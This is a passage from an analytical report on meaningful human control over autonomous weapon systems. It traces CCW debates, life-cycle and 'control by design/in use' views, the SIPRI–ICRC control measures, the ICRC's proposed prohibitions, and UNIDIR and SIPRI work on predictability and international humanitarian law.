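Lewis also thought that American forces in Afghanistan had shown how to do better. From 2009, planners looked for risks to civilians before an operation and placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need of artillery or bombs. They also used surveillance to learn the normal pattern of daily life in an area. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell over time with no apparent harm to the mission, although Lewis gives no figures for the decline. All three of his Afghan incidents happened after the reforms began, so earlier planning evidently did not remove the need for good judgement in the final decisions.

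Lewis also compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. Although drones carry excellent cameras and precise weapons, their rate of incidents with civilian casualties was 10 times that of crewed aircraft. Lewis blamed a complicated command structure and information that did not reach the people who needed it. He noted that the finding applied only to that period and those conditions, but it is still good evidence that a weapon's technical qualities do not determine how safely an armed force uses it.

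Lewis concluded that the CCW should shift its focus from human control, which is a process, to an outcome, fewer unintended attacks. He argued that compliance with IHL would be necessary but not enough, and that states should add a "safety net" of good targeting practice, national policy and new kinds of testing. They should also try autonomous weapons first where there are few civilians, for example under water. He suggested that if such weapons turned out to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, the law might even require their use as a feasible precaution.

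The incidents show that human approval does not guarantee a correct decision, but they do not show that a machine would have decided better. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan are typical of women. That was too late to save the 23 people who died, but the crews had noticed for themselves what everyone before them in the chain had failed to pass on. Uruzgan was a failure of distributed control, because the person who knew about the children was not the one who made the decision.

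Lewis also criticized a weaker position than the one Article 36 held. He took the trigger-pull view from the NGO's 2016 paper, but the NGO had always asked for adequate information as well.

### Control by design and control in use

Control spread across a weapon's life cycle is hard to turn into a rule unless someone specifies which kind of control belongs at each stage. iPRAW, the panel of researchers formed to advise the GGE, distinguished control by design, which is what engineers build into a weapon so that people can control it, from control in use, which is what people do when they plan and carry out an attack. In March 2019 ICRAC told the GGE that it welcomed this distinction, but added that the final responsibility for using force lies in the specific context of its use.

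iPRAW also named two things that a person needs in order to have control: an understanding of the situation and options for intervening. Both have to be present in the design and in the use of the weapon. For example, a weapon may have an excellent abort function and a display that shows what its sensors detect. This is control by design. There is no control in use if nobody is watching the display or if the person watching has no authority to abort.

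How much of each is necessary depends on the attack. In a 2019 statement, iPRAW gave the example of a counterattack against the source of enemy fire. Somebody has to understand the situation at that source and make a legal judgement before the weapon fires, even if the same function would need a different type of control elsewhere. So iPRAW wanted the GGE to describe minimum requirements for human control, and thought that trying to separate automation from autonomy could be a distraction.

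*Focus on Human Control* (iPRAW, August 2019) linked the group's earlier ideas to the requirements of IHL. It examined how human decisions relate to the legal concept of an "attack" and how the operational context affects control. The legal question matters a great deal for the life-cycle view, because no amount of care during development can fulfil the duties that IHL attaches to an attack.

### A scale with five levels

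The same month, ICRAC published a more exact proposal by two of its members, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they gave up the search for one standard that would suit every weapon. They wanted human control to prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives.

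They distinguished five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the human and the program do | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human engages with and selects targets and initiates any attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests alternative targets, and a human chooses which to attack | By default |
| L3 | A program selects targets, and a human must approve them before the attack | By exception: planned attacks on targets known in advance, or attacks in places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts |
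| L4 | A program selects and engages targets, and a human supervises it and can override it and abort the attack | By exception: weapons with exclusively defensive functions, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS |
| L5 | A program selects targets and initiates the attack from goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement | Not acceptable |

States would have to agree internationally on every exception and write it as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would state the level of control. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm makes a weapon less predictable, so it would always count in favour of L1 or L2.

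Amoroso and Tamburrini tested their scheme on guided missiles. If a crew identifies a line of tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, a human has chosen the targets, and the attack counts as L1. If the crew sends Brimstone, the British anti-tank missile, to search a designated area for whatever tanks are there, the missile selects the targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini called this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. In their account, an early version of Brimstone that could only work this way did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

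Limits on area and time could keep a weapon out of L5 only if they were tight enough to make every targeting decision entirely traceable to a human. The CCW's protocol on land mines is much less strict.

This is the most usable scheme of the period because a delegation could put it straight into a treaty. The paper outlines one, with sections on training, control by design and control in use. The scheme has two weak points. L4 depends on a weapon being purely defensive, but UNIDIR had warned in 2017 that an offensive and a defensive system may be physically identical. The scheme would also need governments that own a weapon to agree to the default, and governments that do not own it to agree to each exception.

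### What governments wrote in the same months

Governments were describing the same chain of decisions. In April 2018, the GGE's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, summed up the discussion under four groups of "touch points" between people and machines: research and development; testing, evaluation and reviews; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. On 8 August, Britain submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a paper on human control over weapon development and the targeting cycle. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote Britain's promise in it that British weapons would always be under human control as an "absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority". Australia described its "system of control".

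The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (28 August 2018) recommends looking at all four groups together, because laboratory work might solve a problem that appears in combat, and new rules of engagement might solve one that appears in the laboratory. The United States wanted weapons to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and argued that this was different from having control over the weapon. An operator can control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if he presses a button by reflex to approve whatever it recommends. The United States used this example to argue against the phrase "meaningful human control", although the NGO Article 36 had earlier used nearly the same example to argue for it.

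In a second, contrasting American example, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot afterwards. The system removes the pilot's control but still does what the pilot wants. Nobody disputes that a pilot wants to survive, but a commander's intention is much less obvious when a weapon that searches for targets has to apply it to objects the commander has never seen.

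The United States concluded that states should exchange their practices and review their own weapons, because new technology would soon make any international standard obsolete. The life-cycle view suited this position because, if control consists of tests, training, legal reviews and rules of engagement, a country that already has them can say it meets the requirement.

Lewis and Ekelhof did not reach their shared view independently. Lewis cited Ekelhof's article before it came out, and Ekelhof cited CNA's earlier work on drones and on the Patriot accident. Lewis also started from three stages (development, activation and operation) that Neil Davison of the ICRC had published in November 2017. Ekelhof's argument resembles a Dutch policy known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini traced that policy to a 2015 report by two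 Dutch advisory bodies, three years before her article.

The American paper cites the Defense Department's own directive and legal authorities, but no study by an outside institute. It credits the touch points to the chair. It also mentions unnamed past studies of the Patriot accidents, which may include CNA's. CNA (2018) announced Lewis's report on 10 April, during the session that Gill was summarising, and CNA's *Larry Lewis* lists a statement to the GGE on 29 August, the day after the date on the American paper. None of this shows that Gill or the Americans used Lewis's work. The United States had required tests, training and reviews since 2012, so it did not need to learn about them from him.

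iPRAW's vocabulary is easier to follow. Amoroso and Tamburrini credited "control by design" to an iPRAW report of March 2018, so the distinction is older than *Focus on Human Control*. A year after that first report, Brazil told the GGE that the concepts of control by design and control in use "can be useful". The quoted passage does not name iPRAW, but the panel is the likely source. The phrase "entire life cycle" is harder to assign to anyone. The GGE adopted it in August 2018 and kept it in the guiding principles of 2019.

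### Who decided on this attack?

Suppose an armed force sends a loitering munition to search a large area for enemy vehicles. Engineers have tested it, lawyers have reviewed it, a commander has approved the mission and the operator has launched it correctly. It destroys a lorry that none of them had considered. Each of them exercised some control and can point to the control the others exercised, but nobody decided to attack that lorry.

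This is the main objection to the life-cycle view, and several organisations raised it. In March 2019 the ICRC told the GGE that neither control in the wider loop nor carrying out a commander's intention adequately captured what IHL requires. Article 36, responding to a later British paper in its *Letter to the UK government*, worried that British thinking might focus too much on the early stages of research and development. In 2023 the United Kingdom called human judgement over the outcomes essential, but its list of accountability measures ran from the first concept to the decision to deploy a system and did not mention the individual attack.

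Ekelhof conceded part of the objection, writing that new technology in the targeting process could shift responsibility towards senior officers or developers, and could lead to "a lack of accountability" if nobody thought through its effects first.

One possible reply is that the objection misdescribes a planned strike, because people did decide on the airfield, and more carefully than a pilot could have in the last minute. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accepted this, so they allowed L3 for planned attacks, but they still wanted a person to confirm that nothing relevant had changed since the planning. They found the wider loop "largely unhelpful" for targets that nobody knows in advance, and the example of the lorry shows why.

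The United States replied that commanders must make the legal judgements themselves and remain responsible for using the weapon, however automated it is. They might send it only into an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or let it attack only signals that civilian objects do not normally emit. With limits like these, the commander has judged everything the weapon may hit. The reply is sound in such cases, but responsibility alone does not ensure such limits, since a commander can be responsible for a search over a wide area and still have no idea what is in it.

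Lewis would answer that a last-moment decision is worth little if it is wrong. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* reports that he told a panel that broader human involvement may be better than having humans decide on the final engagement. That may well be true if one has to choose between the two, but his own evidence gives no reason to choose. The measures in Afghanistan prepared soldiers to make better decisions while leaving those decisions to them.

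Others wanted to keep control at every stage while giving most weight to the attack itself. Brazil said that the brunt of the obligations under IHL falls on the use of a weapon, particularly the decision to engage, and the 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC also has a section on use. On this reading, design and testing are necessary for control in the attack but cannot replace it. That answers the objection, but it means giving up the idea that earlier control can always make up for too little control at the end.

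The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a blog post that followed a round table in Melbourne in March 2018, suggested treating human involvement and control as separate questions. If there are good reasons for a minimum of human involvement, such as that governments might go to war more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk, states could require it directly instead of deriving it from "control". They would then not have to settle whether programming counts as control. But they would have to agree openly that a person must take part in the operation, and the United States had just argued against setting any new standard.

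## The 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report: three types of control measure

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) argued that the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the user does not choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will use force. A person activates the weapon, but it strikes when its sensors detect something in the environment that matches a stored target profile. A loitering munition may therefore destroy a lorry nobody had considered while working exactly as its engineers intended. Better sensors would not change this, because a weapon whose user chose the target, time and place would no longer be autonomous.

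SIPRI and the ICRC published the report on 2 June 2020. In its press release, SIPRI (2020) called it the first to outline specific measures that can compensate for this unpredictability. That claim is slightly overstated, since UNIDIR had listed its parameters in 2014 and the ICRC its three elements in 2018, but neither had gone into as much practical detail.

The report grew out of a workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019, funded by the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. Richard Moyes, Merel Ekelhof and Larry Lewis took part, so the report partly synthesizes earlier studies and should not count as independent confirmation of them. The participants worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, varying the presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors and the communication link. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that probably no single combination of measures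 suits every situation. This and the other findings are theirs rather than the participants', and the report does not include the scenarios or the participants' answers, so outsiders cannot tell how widely the participants agreed.

### The legal test of "reasonable certainty"

IHL requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to judge whether it is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues gave three reasons why this is harder when the environment triggers the weapon:

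- The judgements involve values, above all in assessing proportionality, but the weapon works with technical indicators.
- The judgements depend on circumstances, and these change. A house that enemy soldiers are using may be a lawful target in the morning and a civilian home again once they have left.
- Users have to limit a weapon's effects, which they can do only if they can foresee them, and the effects depend on what the weapon encounters.

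The ICRC's 2016 meeting had left open when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues chose the moment of activation, because the weapon then endangers everyone and everything in its area that fits the target profile, much as a mine does once laid. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) later took the same view and gave the further reason that people have to make the legal assessments, and after activation the weapon needs no person to select and strike targets. This places a heavy burden on commanders, who have to judge every strike the weapon might carry out before it has found a target.

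The workshop participants disagreed about whether technology could relieve commanders of this burden. One group thought engineers might eventually solve all three problems, so that a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user. The other thought IHL requires people to make these judgements however good the weapon is. In practice, both groups agreed that users should at least control how the weapon operates, where they use it and how they interact with it.

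The two schools agree about present weapons, but their agreement may not last, and they could still disagree about a treaty. The technological school sees the measures as making up for defects that engineers may one day remove. A government that takes this view would have little reason to accept a permanent treaty limit on, say, the search area.

Boulanin and colleagues combined the legal requirements into one test. Users must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of the weapon in the place where they use it, and must be able to limit those effects as IHL requires. That certainty requires them to understand the weapon, the environment and how the two will interact. Users can meet the test if the weapon attacks only warships or incoming missiles, which are military objectives by their nature and will remain so while the weapon operates. A bridge is a lawful target only in certain circumstances,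 so users would also have to control what happens around the bridge in real time.

Boulanin and colleagues did not specify how much certainty counts as "reasonable". Some flexibility is unavoidable, because commanders never have complete information and the law does not expect them to. But two commanders with the same weapon could honestly reach different answers, and a government could apply the test leniently to its own forces. The test is useful mainly because it focuses on the weapon's effects. A commander who does not know what is in the search area cannot pass it by pointing to a legal review or good training.

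### What ethics adds

Boulanin and colleagues distinguished two ethical approaches. In one, the results-driven approach, the question is whether using the weapon will cause more or less harm, and less human control is acceptable if it saves lives. The answer can depend on whose lives come first. A commander may feel obliged to use the weapon to protect his own soldiers, while civilians nearby mostly want to be safe from it.

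A process-driven approach focuses on how someone decides to kill. It requires a person who intends the result, can explain the reasons for it and answers for them to others. Autonomous weapons distance that person from the result in time, space and understanding. Users may come to feel that the machine is responsible, an effect researchers call a "moral buffer". They also lose the chance to show mercy by not shooting when the law allows it, because the weapon fires whenever the data match the target profile. Programming it to recognize a white flag would cover one case but leave no one to respond to unforeseen ones.

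Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that a strict process-driven approach would require a person to reason about every use of force. This would rule out autonomous weapons wherever they endanger people or their property, with a possible exception for weapons that attack missiles, drones and other unoccupied military targets. They also warned that dividing control among many people may weaken each person's sense of responsibility, which is a problem for the life-cycle view that a long chain of decision-makers is a strength.

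### People as supervisors

Armed forces have their own reasons for keeping control, because they want weapons that spare their own troops and serve the commander's plan. Boulanin and colleagues therefore looked at how well people supervise automated systems. The ICRC's 2019 report had already described two of the problems they found. Operators trust machines too much, especially when they have other tasks, and they may be unable to take over in an emergency, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A third problem is under-trust, when operators ignore correct information, often because the system has raised false alarms before. Their example was the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

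After the Patriot accidents, the commander asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Boulanin and colleagues took this quotation from John Hawley, a US Army specialist. Hawley thought that operators need to know how the system works, where its limits are and how to handle rare situations. They have to keep practising, because unused skills fade.

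One supervisor is usually not enough. Boulanin and colleagues cited a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people that a team of robots needs:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. If anything like this holds for autonomous weapons, a swarm will be hard to supervise properly, since part of its appeal is that a few people can deploy many drones.

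Some of the other evidence is weaker. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a 2012 blog post, which said that software could not understand why people were smiling in a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank. Software has since become far better at explaining such pictures. Boulanin and colleagues also claimed that humans directly supervise all existing autonomous weapons, although they had just described land mines as autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise. When the ICRC described current practice a year later, it wrote that humans supervise "almost all" such weapons.

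### Who controls what, when and how

Boulanin and colleagues then answered four questions that earlier studies had often mixed together.

The people who exercise control are the users, meaning everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack. They can include a commander, planners and several operators with different tasks.

The SIPRI–ICRC report says that humans should control the use of the weapon in a specific attack and the consequences of that attack. UNIDIR had left states to decide whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions or the attack.

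Boulanin and colleagues argued that people should exercise control at every stage, from the first study of a weapon to its use, but that what control requires during an attack determines what people have to do earlier. If users must be able to intervene, for example, engineers have to build a suitable interface, and testers have to find out whether operators can work with it. The researchers thought diplomats had tended to treat all the stages as equally important, and argued that human involvement at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the point of use.

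Human control requires a combination of measures that gives users reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and lets them exercise judgement and intent in the use of force. The combination must also be ethically acceptable, militarily effective and safe for friendly forces.

### The measures

Boulanin and colleagues sorted the measures into three types.

| Type | Measure | What people do |
|---|---|---|
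| Weapon's parameters of use | Target type and profile | Restrict the weapon to certain objects, such as tanks or missiles, define them narrowly, and put places such as schools and hospitals on a no-strike list |
| | Area and time | Fix the weapon in place or confine it to an area, and limit how long it stays active |
| | Effects | Choose and limit the type and number of munitions |
| | Fail-safe mechanism | Make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or exceeds its limits |
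| Environment | Understanding of the situation | Study the area beforehand and keep watching it |
| | Exclusion of protected people and objects | Use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep them away while it is active |
| | Zones, barriers and warnings | Declare a closed zone at sea or in the air, or put up fences and signs on land |
| Human–machine interaction | Supervision | Follow what the weapon is doing |
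| | Intervention and deactivation | Veto or override an attack, take over control, or switch the weapon off |
| | Training | Teach users how the weapon behaves and when not to trust it |

Four features of the design affect how much control the third type provides. The user may see the target directly or on video, or only as a symbol on a radar screen. The user may choose each target, pick from a list, approve the weapon's choice or only be able to veto it. An order may take milliseconds or minutes to reach the weapon. And the user may or may not understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour.

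Boulanin and colleagues took the four ways of choosing a target from an earlier version of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. They warned that a weapon that seems to be under remote control is effectively autonomous if its operators approve whatever the machine suggests. Whether a weapon is autonomous can therefore depend on how its crew behaves, which inspectors could not establish by looking at the hardware.

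In 2018, the ICRC listed predictability as one of three elements of human control. In the 2020 report, it became the purpose of all the control measures. This is an improvement because a commander cannot directly order a weapon to be predictable, but can impose measures such as a smaller search area.

The measures can partly replace one another. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot consider each shot, so the weapon needs stricter limits on what it may shoot at and on who may be nearby. Boulanin and colleagues thought that some human supervision, or even remote control, is probably necessary in all circumstances when a weapon attacks people. They thought supervision might be unnecessary for attacks on objects in a few narrow cases where the other two types of measure already give enough certainty.

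That exception is a concession by the ICRC, which had called supervision an absolute minimum ten months earlier. It also brings the joint report closer to the CCW's protocol on mines. But Boulanin and colleagues did not apply the exception consistently. They concluded that any scenario would probably need all three types of control measure.

The 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report also sets no figures for any measure. According to the report, writing criteria for human control in technical detail could be counterproductive because weapons and missions differ too much. Governments therefore have a checklist but no indication of how small an area or how short a time would be enough.

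### An illustration: a munition that searches for radars

In an example with invented figures, an armed force launches a munition with one warhead that searches for radar signals over 400 km² for 6 hours. A simple measure of exposure is the area multiplied by the time, which gives 2,400 km²-hours. If the commander limits the search to 25 km² and 30 minutes, exposure falls to 12.5 km²-hours. The smaller area reduces exposure by a factor of 16 and the shorter time by a factor of 12, for a combined factor of 192.

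The risk of a wrong strike does not necessarily fall by as much. An airport radar transmits all day, so the munition may find it within minutes, and a shorter search may not help. If the only airport in the region lies inside the 25 km², the smaller area does not protect it. The length of the search matters more for things that move, such as a civilian ship that switches on its radar as it enters the area.

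The limits probably help most by reducing what the commander has to find out. Her staff may be able to identify every transmitter in 25 km² and expect that list to stay accurate for half an hour. For 400 km² and 6 hours, they would have to rely largely on guesses. She could then add further measures, though each leaves some risks.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km² and 30 minutes | Strikes on transmitters that nobody knew about | Civilian radars inside the area, people near any radar |
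| Target limit: only signals from one type of military radar | Strikes on airport, weather and ships' radars | Friendly forces with the same type, imitation signals, people near a genuine target |
| Exclusion of civilians: launch only if surveillance finds none in the area | Civilian deaths from a strike on a lawful target | Civilians whom the surveillance missed or who arrive later, wounded or surrendering soldiers |
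| Abort link | Strikes that an operator recognizes as wrong in time | Jamming, delay, an inattentive operator, a wrong target that looks right on the screen |

Fences, signs and closed zones can keep civilians out only where the weapon's user controls the area, as a navy does around its own ships. Enemy radars are normally on enemy territory, where the commander can only choose a place and time at which civilians are absent. Controls on the environment therefore suit defensive weapons much better than weapons that search for targets.

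The limits also make the weapon less useful militarily. To choose the right 25 km², the commander must already know roughly where the radar is. The US Navy's anti-ship missile of the 1980s had the same problem. An autonomous munition still has some advantage over an ordinary missile against a mobile radar that transmits only briefly, but much of its appeal is that it can search areas where nobody knows what is there, and reasonable certainty is hardest to achieve in those areas.

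### The five recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues ended with five recommendations to states:

1. Concentrate on how the measures for human control apply in practice.
2. Use the measures as a basis for any internationally agreed limits, whether these are new rules, standards or best practices.
3. Clarify where IHL already limits autonomous weapons and where new rules, standards or guidance may be necessary.
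4. Build anything new on the existing legal limits and on current military practice, and write it in terms of types of weapon, the manner and circumstances of use, and human supervision.
5. Consider human control when studying, developing and acquiring weapons.

None of the five recommendations calls for a treaty. Governments that thought existing law was sufficient and governments that wanted a ban could both accept all of them. This made the report easy to use in a forum that works by consensus, but it left open whether any limit should bind a government that did not want it.

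### Changes after launch, and an enemy who interferes

After a weapon is launched, its target may stop being lawful, or civilians may come near it. Limits on the type of target mostly address the first problem. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC compared military objectives by nature, such as radars and tanks, with vehicles that are lawful targets only while soldiers use them. A weapon that attacks enemy soldiers' utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A military radar is much less likely to change status during a short mission.

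Limits on the target do not protect people who come near the radar. Shorter missions reduce the risk, but a bus can still stop beside a radar within 30 minutes. According to the ICRC, commanders must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. They must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. If nobody could have foreseen the bus, the commander may have acted lawfully even though the passengers were killed. The measures can therefore make an attack lawful without removing the danger to civilians, as is also the case with ordinary weapons.

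An abort link would help with the bus, but an enemy can jam it, and jamming is one reason armed forces want autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues advised stricter limits on the weapon where jamming is likely.

Someone also has to decide in advance what the munition does when the link fails. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can protect every radar with a jammer. If it continues, the enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link. Boulanin and colleagues listed fail-safe mechanisms for malfunctions and for weapons that go outside their limits, but did not say whether a lost link should trigger one. Their test seems to imply that a commander who expects jamming must be reasonably certain of the effects without the link, and should treat the link as an extra precaution.

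Other measures are vulnerable too. An enemy can imitate the signal of a military radar, and false satellite navigation signals might lead a munition out of its permitted area. The ICRC wanted users to understand how a weapon reacts to such deception before they activate it. The most robust measure in the example is probably to choose an area without civilians, since a munition that strikes a decoy there harms no civilians, although this offers no protection if the munition strays outside the area.

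### The objection to targeting people

The measures address the results-driven concern fairly well, because they reduce the number of wrong strikes, but they only partly address the process-driven concern. Even if a weapon killed only soldiers whom IHL allows it to kill, within a small area and a short time, someone who objects to encoding people as targets would still object, because the weapon would have selected each soldier by matching sensor data to a profile.

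Boulanin and colleagues called weapons that target people ethically "particularly problematic". They listed the exclusion of human targets as a possible measure but did not recommend it outright, writing only that ethical considerations "may demand additional constraints". Eleven months later, the ICRC recommended making the exclusion a rule.

### The ICRC's position of May 2021

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules, with two prohibitions and regulation of all other autonomous weapons. It had previously left open whether limits should be set through law, policy standards or shared practices.

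| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | ICRC, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Restrict the type of target | Limit the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature |
| Limit area, time and effects | Limit duration, geographical scope and scale of use |
| Use the weapon where there are no civilians, or keep them out | Limit the situations of use, for example to places without civilians |
| Supervise, intervene and deactivate | Require effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation |
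| Consider excluding human targets | Prohibit weapons designed or used to apply force against people |
| Approve only weapons whose functioning people can understand, predict and explain | Prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| Provide fail-safe mechanisms and training | Not named in the recommendations |

The ICRC named the joint report as one of the works behind its position and quoted its passage on human targets in a footnote. It also described the central problem in nearly the same words, saying that the user does not choose or know the specific target, time and place. The ICRC clearly drew on the report, but some of the report's ideas had come from the ICRC itself. Neil Davison, who represented the ICRC in the CCW talks, and Netta Goussac, who had worked for it until 2020, helped write the report, and the ICRC's own 2018 paper had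 already proposed limits on tasks, targets, space and time.

The ICRC made several of the ideas stricter. Boulanin and colleagues had used military objectives by nature as an example of targets a user can be reasonably certain about, and the ICRC proposed limiting targets to such objectives. Its term "scale of use" includes the number of strikes a weapon may carry out. This goes further than a limit on area and time, because a weapon with many munitions can do a great deal of harm in a small area within minutes.

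The prohibition on unpredictable weapons rests on existing law, which forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's main example was a weapon whose reliance on machine learning means nobody can tell what will trigger it, or that changes its own targeting criteria during use. But the ICRC also held that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, so the prohibition covers only those that are "sufficiently" unpredictable. An expert told Defense One (2021) that states would start to argue about what counts as "unpredictable" if the recommendations gained support. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC had influenced earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

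The ICRC gave two reasons for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. The ethical reason was that such weapons would amount to "death by algorithm". The legal reason was that a person's status can change within moments and depends on behaviour that no target profile can capture. In 2025, the ICRC gave the example of a soldier who puts down his weapon and raises his hands. To a sensor, he may look much like a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if he wants to help the enemy, but not if he wants to make money.

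The legal reason supports the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects better than the ethical one does. A tank usually has a crew, so a weapon that may attack tanks will kill people whom nobody chose individually. The ICRC conceded that its ethical concerns extend to all autonomous weapons that endanger people, and called them "most acute" where people are the target. A critic who rejects death by algorithm on principle could fairly ask why it matters so much whether a soldier is inside a tank. The ICRC can reply that a tank remains a military objective from one moment to the next and that a sensor can recognize a tank more reliably than it can recognize surrender. This is a good reply about the risk of unlawful attacks, but it does not address the critic's concern about the soldier's dignity.

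Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that such weapons may comply with IHL better than people do. The ICRC replied that people use the weapon in either case, so one should instead compare attacks on targets they choose with attacks on targets they do not choose. On that basis, it claimed that autonomous weapons reduce precision. This is plausible if the alternative is a guided missile aimed at a known radar, but less convincing if the alternative is to shell the whole area because nobody knows where the radar is.

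The ICRC has kept this structure. In March 2026, it again asked for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and limit the targets, duration, scale and geographic scope of all others (ICRC, 2026).

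## Later UNIDIR and SIPRI studies: predictability, interfaces and existing law

By mid-2020, SIPRI and the ICRC had given delegates a practical checklist for human control, with three types of measures covering the weapon, its environment and its interaction with people. But a commander can take measures of all three types and still lack control. The weapon's software may behave differently in war than in tests, its operator may watch the screen without understanding what is happening, and lawyers may disagree about what the operator has to know. UNIDIR and SIPRI examined these problems over the next two years.

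### Predictable and understandable

In the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) examined predictability and understandability, two qualities that people commonly demand of artificial intelligence. A predictable system does what its users expect, and an understandable one does it for reasons they can follow. The study came out on 22 September 2020, the second day of a GGE session (*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*). In its press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR complained of "significant ambiguity" about what the two terms meant, although they were central to the debate. Holland Michel also asked how predictable and understandable a weapon must be for a given use, and how to ensure this.

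A weapon can be easy to understand but hard to predict. A munition that attacks any source of a certain radar signal follows a simple rule, but its user can't predict which radar it will strike. Machine-learning software may have the opposite problem. Suppose engineers train a weapon to recognize tanks from photographs taken mostly in a desert, and it then finds nearly every tank in desert trials. It may have learned the shape of a tank, or it may rely partly on the sand in the background. The test results would look the same in both cases, and the difference would appear only when somebody used the weapon in a forest. One reason to understand how the software recognizes tanks is therefore to find out how far its test results can be trusted.

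### Why good test results may not carry over

In *Known Unknowns* (2021), UNIDIR traced such surprises to data. An autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data engineers used to develop and test it. In war, smoke may hide half a vehicle, dust may degrade a sensor, and the enemy may paint or cover its equipment in ways that engineers never tested. UNIDIR concluded that some failures are inevitable, but that users cannot anticipate when or how they will happen.

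If a weapon makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent test encounters, there is 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A munition with that record could still misclassify up to about three of every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examined, on average. This limit holds only if encounters in war resemble those in the test, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Another 10,000 error-free tests under the same conditions would lower the limit but make it no more relevant to other conditions.

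More varied data would help. UNIDIR's 2023 primer on synthetic data says that these artificial imitations of real data could stand in where real data are lacking, but warns of significant risks. One difficulty is that engineers can simulate only the conditions they have thought of.

This matters for the "reasonable certainty" that SIPRI and the ICRC had demanded of users. If some failures cannot be anticipated, nobody can be certain how a complex weapon will behave in every situation. A commander can more realistically be certain how bad a failure could be, by considering what else in the area the weapon might hit. On this view, the absence of civilians from the area is a better basis for certainty than an excellent test record.

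### What SIPRI asked governments

In SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) turned from the technology to the law. Governments had long agreed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and the three researchers examined whether governments also agreed on what IHL requires people to do. They described the report as a mapping exercise and took no position on whether states needed a treaty. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the report, and the experts consulted included Merel Ekelhof, Rebecca Crootof and the ICRC's Neil Davison, so it came from much the same circle as the earlier studies.

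SIPRI derived three conditions for the lawful use of an autonomous weapon. People must be able to reliably foresee its effects, administer its operation so that it stays within the law, and trace its actions back to whoever was responsible. Tracing was the least familiar condition, and SIPRI observed that it had not featured prominently in the GGE. It would require records of, for example, who set the target profile and who ordered the launch. Without them, investigators might know that a weapon had struck a school but not whether a person was at fault.

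SIPRI asked who must do what, when and where to meet these conditions. Governments had given conflicting answers in their papers from the preceding years.

| Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| May software make the judgements that IHL requires? | Australia, Britain, Russia and the United States treated this largely as a question of what the technology can do in the circumstances | Switzerland, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of nine states including Austria and Brazil held that people must make them |
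| Who is responsible for the decision to use the weapon? | Spain and Switzerland pointed to the commander who authorizes it | Israel and Venezuela accepted that several people in the chain of command may share responsibility |
| What data may identify a person as a target? | Some states accepted location, or markers such as age and gait, as an aid | Others doubted that anyone could lawfully tell combatants from civilians in this way |

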